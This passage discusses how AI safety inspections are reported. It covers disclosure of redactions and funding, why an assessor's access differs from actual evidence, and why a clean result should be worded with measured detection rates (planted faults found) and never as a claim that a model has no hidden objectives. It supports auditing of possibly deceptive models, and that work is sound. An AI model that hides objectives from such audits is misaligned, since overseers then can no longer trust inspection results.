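The terms that Mowshowitz quotes for Apollo Research's work at OpenAI are a useful model for disclosing the limits of an inspection. Apollo's two public reports will list the questions it could not assess, and Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. A report should also name who requested each redaction and who approved the final text. Otherwise readers can't tell whether the company redacted something to protect a trade secret or to avoid embarrassment. Readers also need to know who paid for the inspection and whether the company could have stopped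 publication.

A long description of access can make an inspection sound more conclusive than it was. The think tank Brookings made this point in the title of a 2026 article, *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence*. One assessor may have had the weights for four months and run one probe without controls. Another may have had only black-box access and run 3,000 independent tests without a failure. The second assessor has better evidence about how often the model fails on cases like the ones tested.

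The wording of a clean result matters most, since readers will probably shorten it. No current inspection can support the claim "The model has no hidden objectives." A reader can use the statement "Our methods found 41 of 50 planted faults and found none in version 4.2" because it shows how often the methods miss faults.
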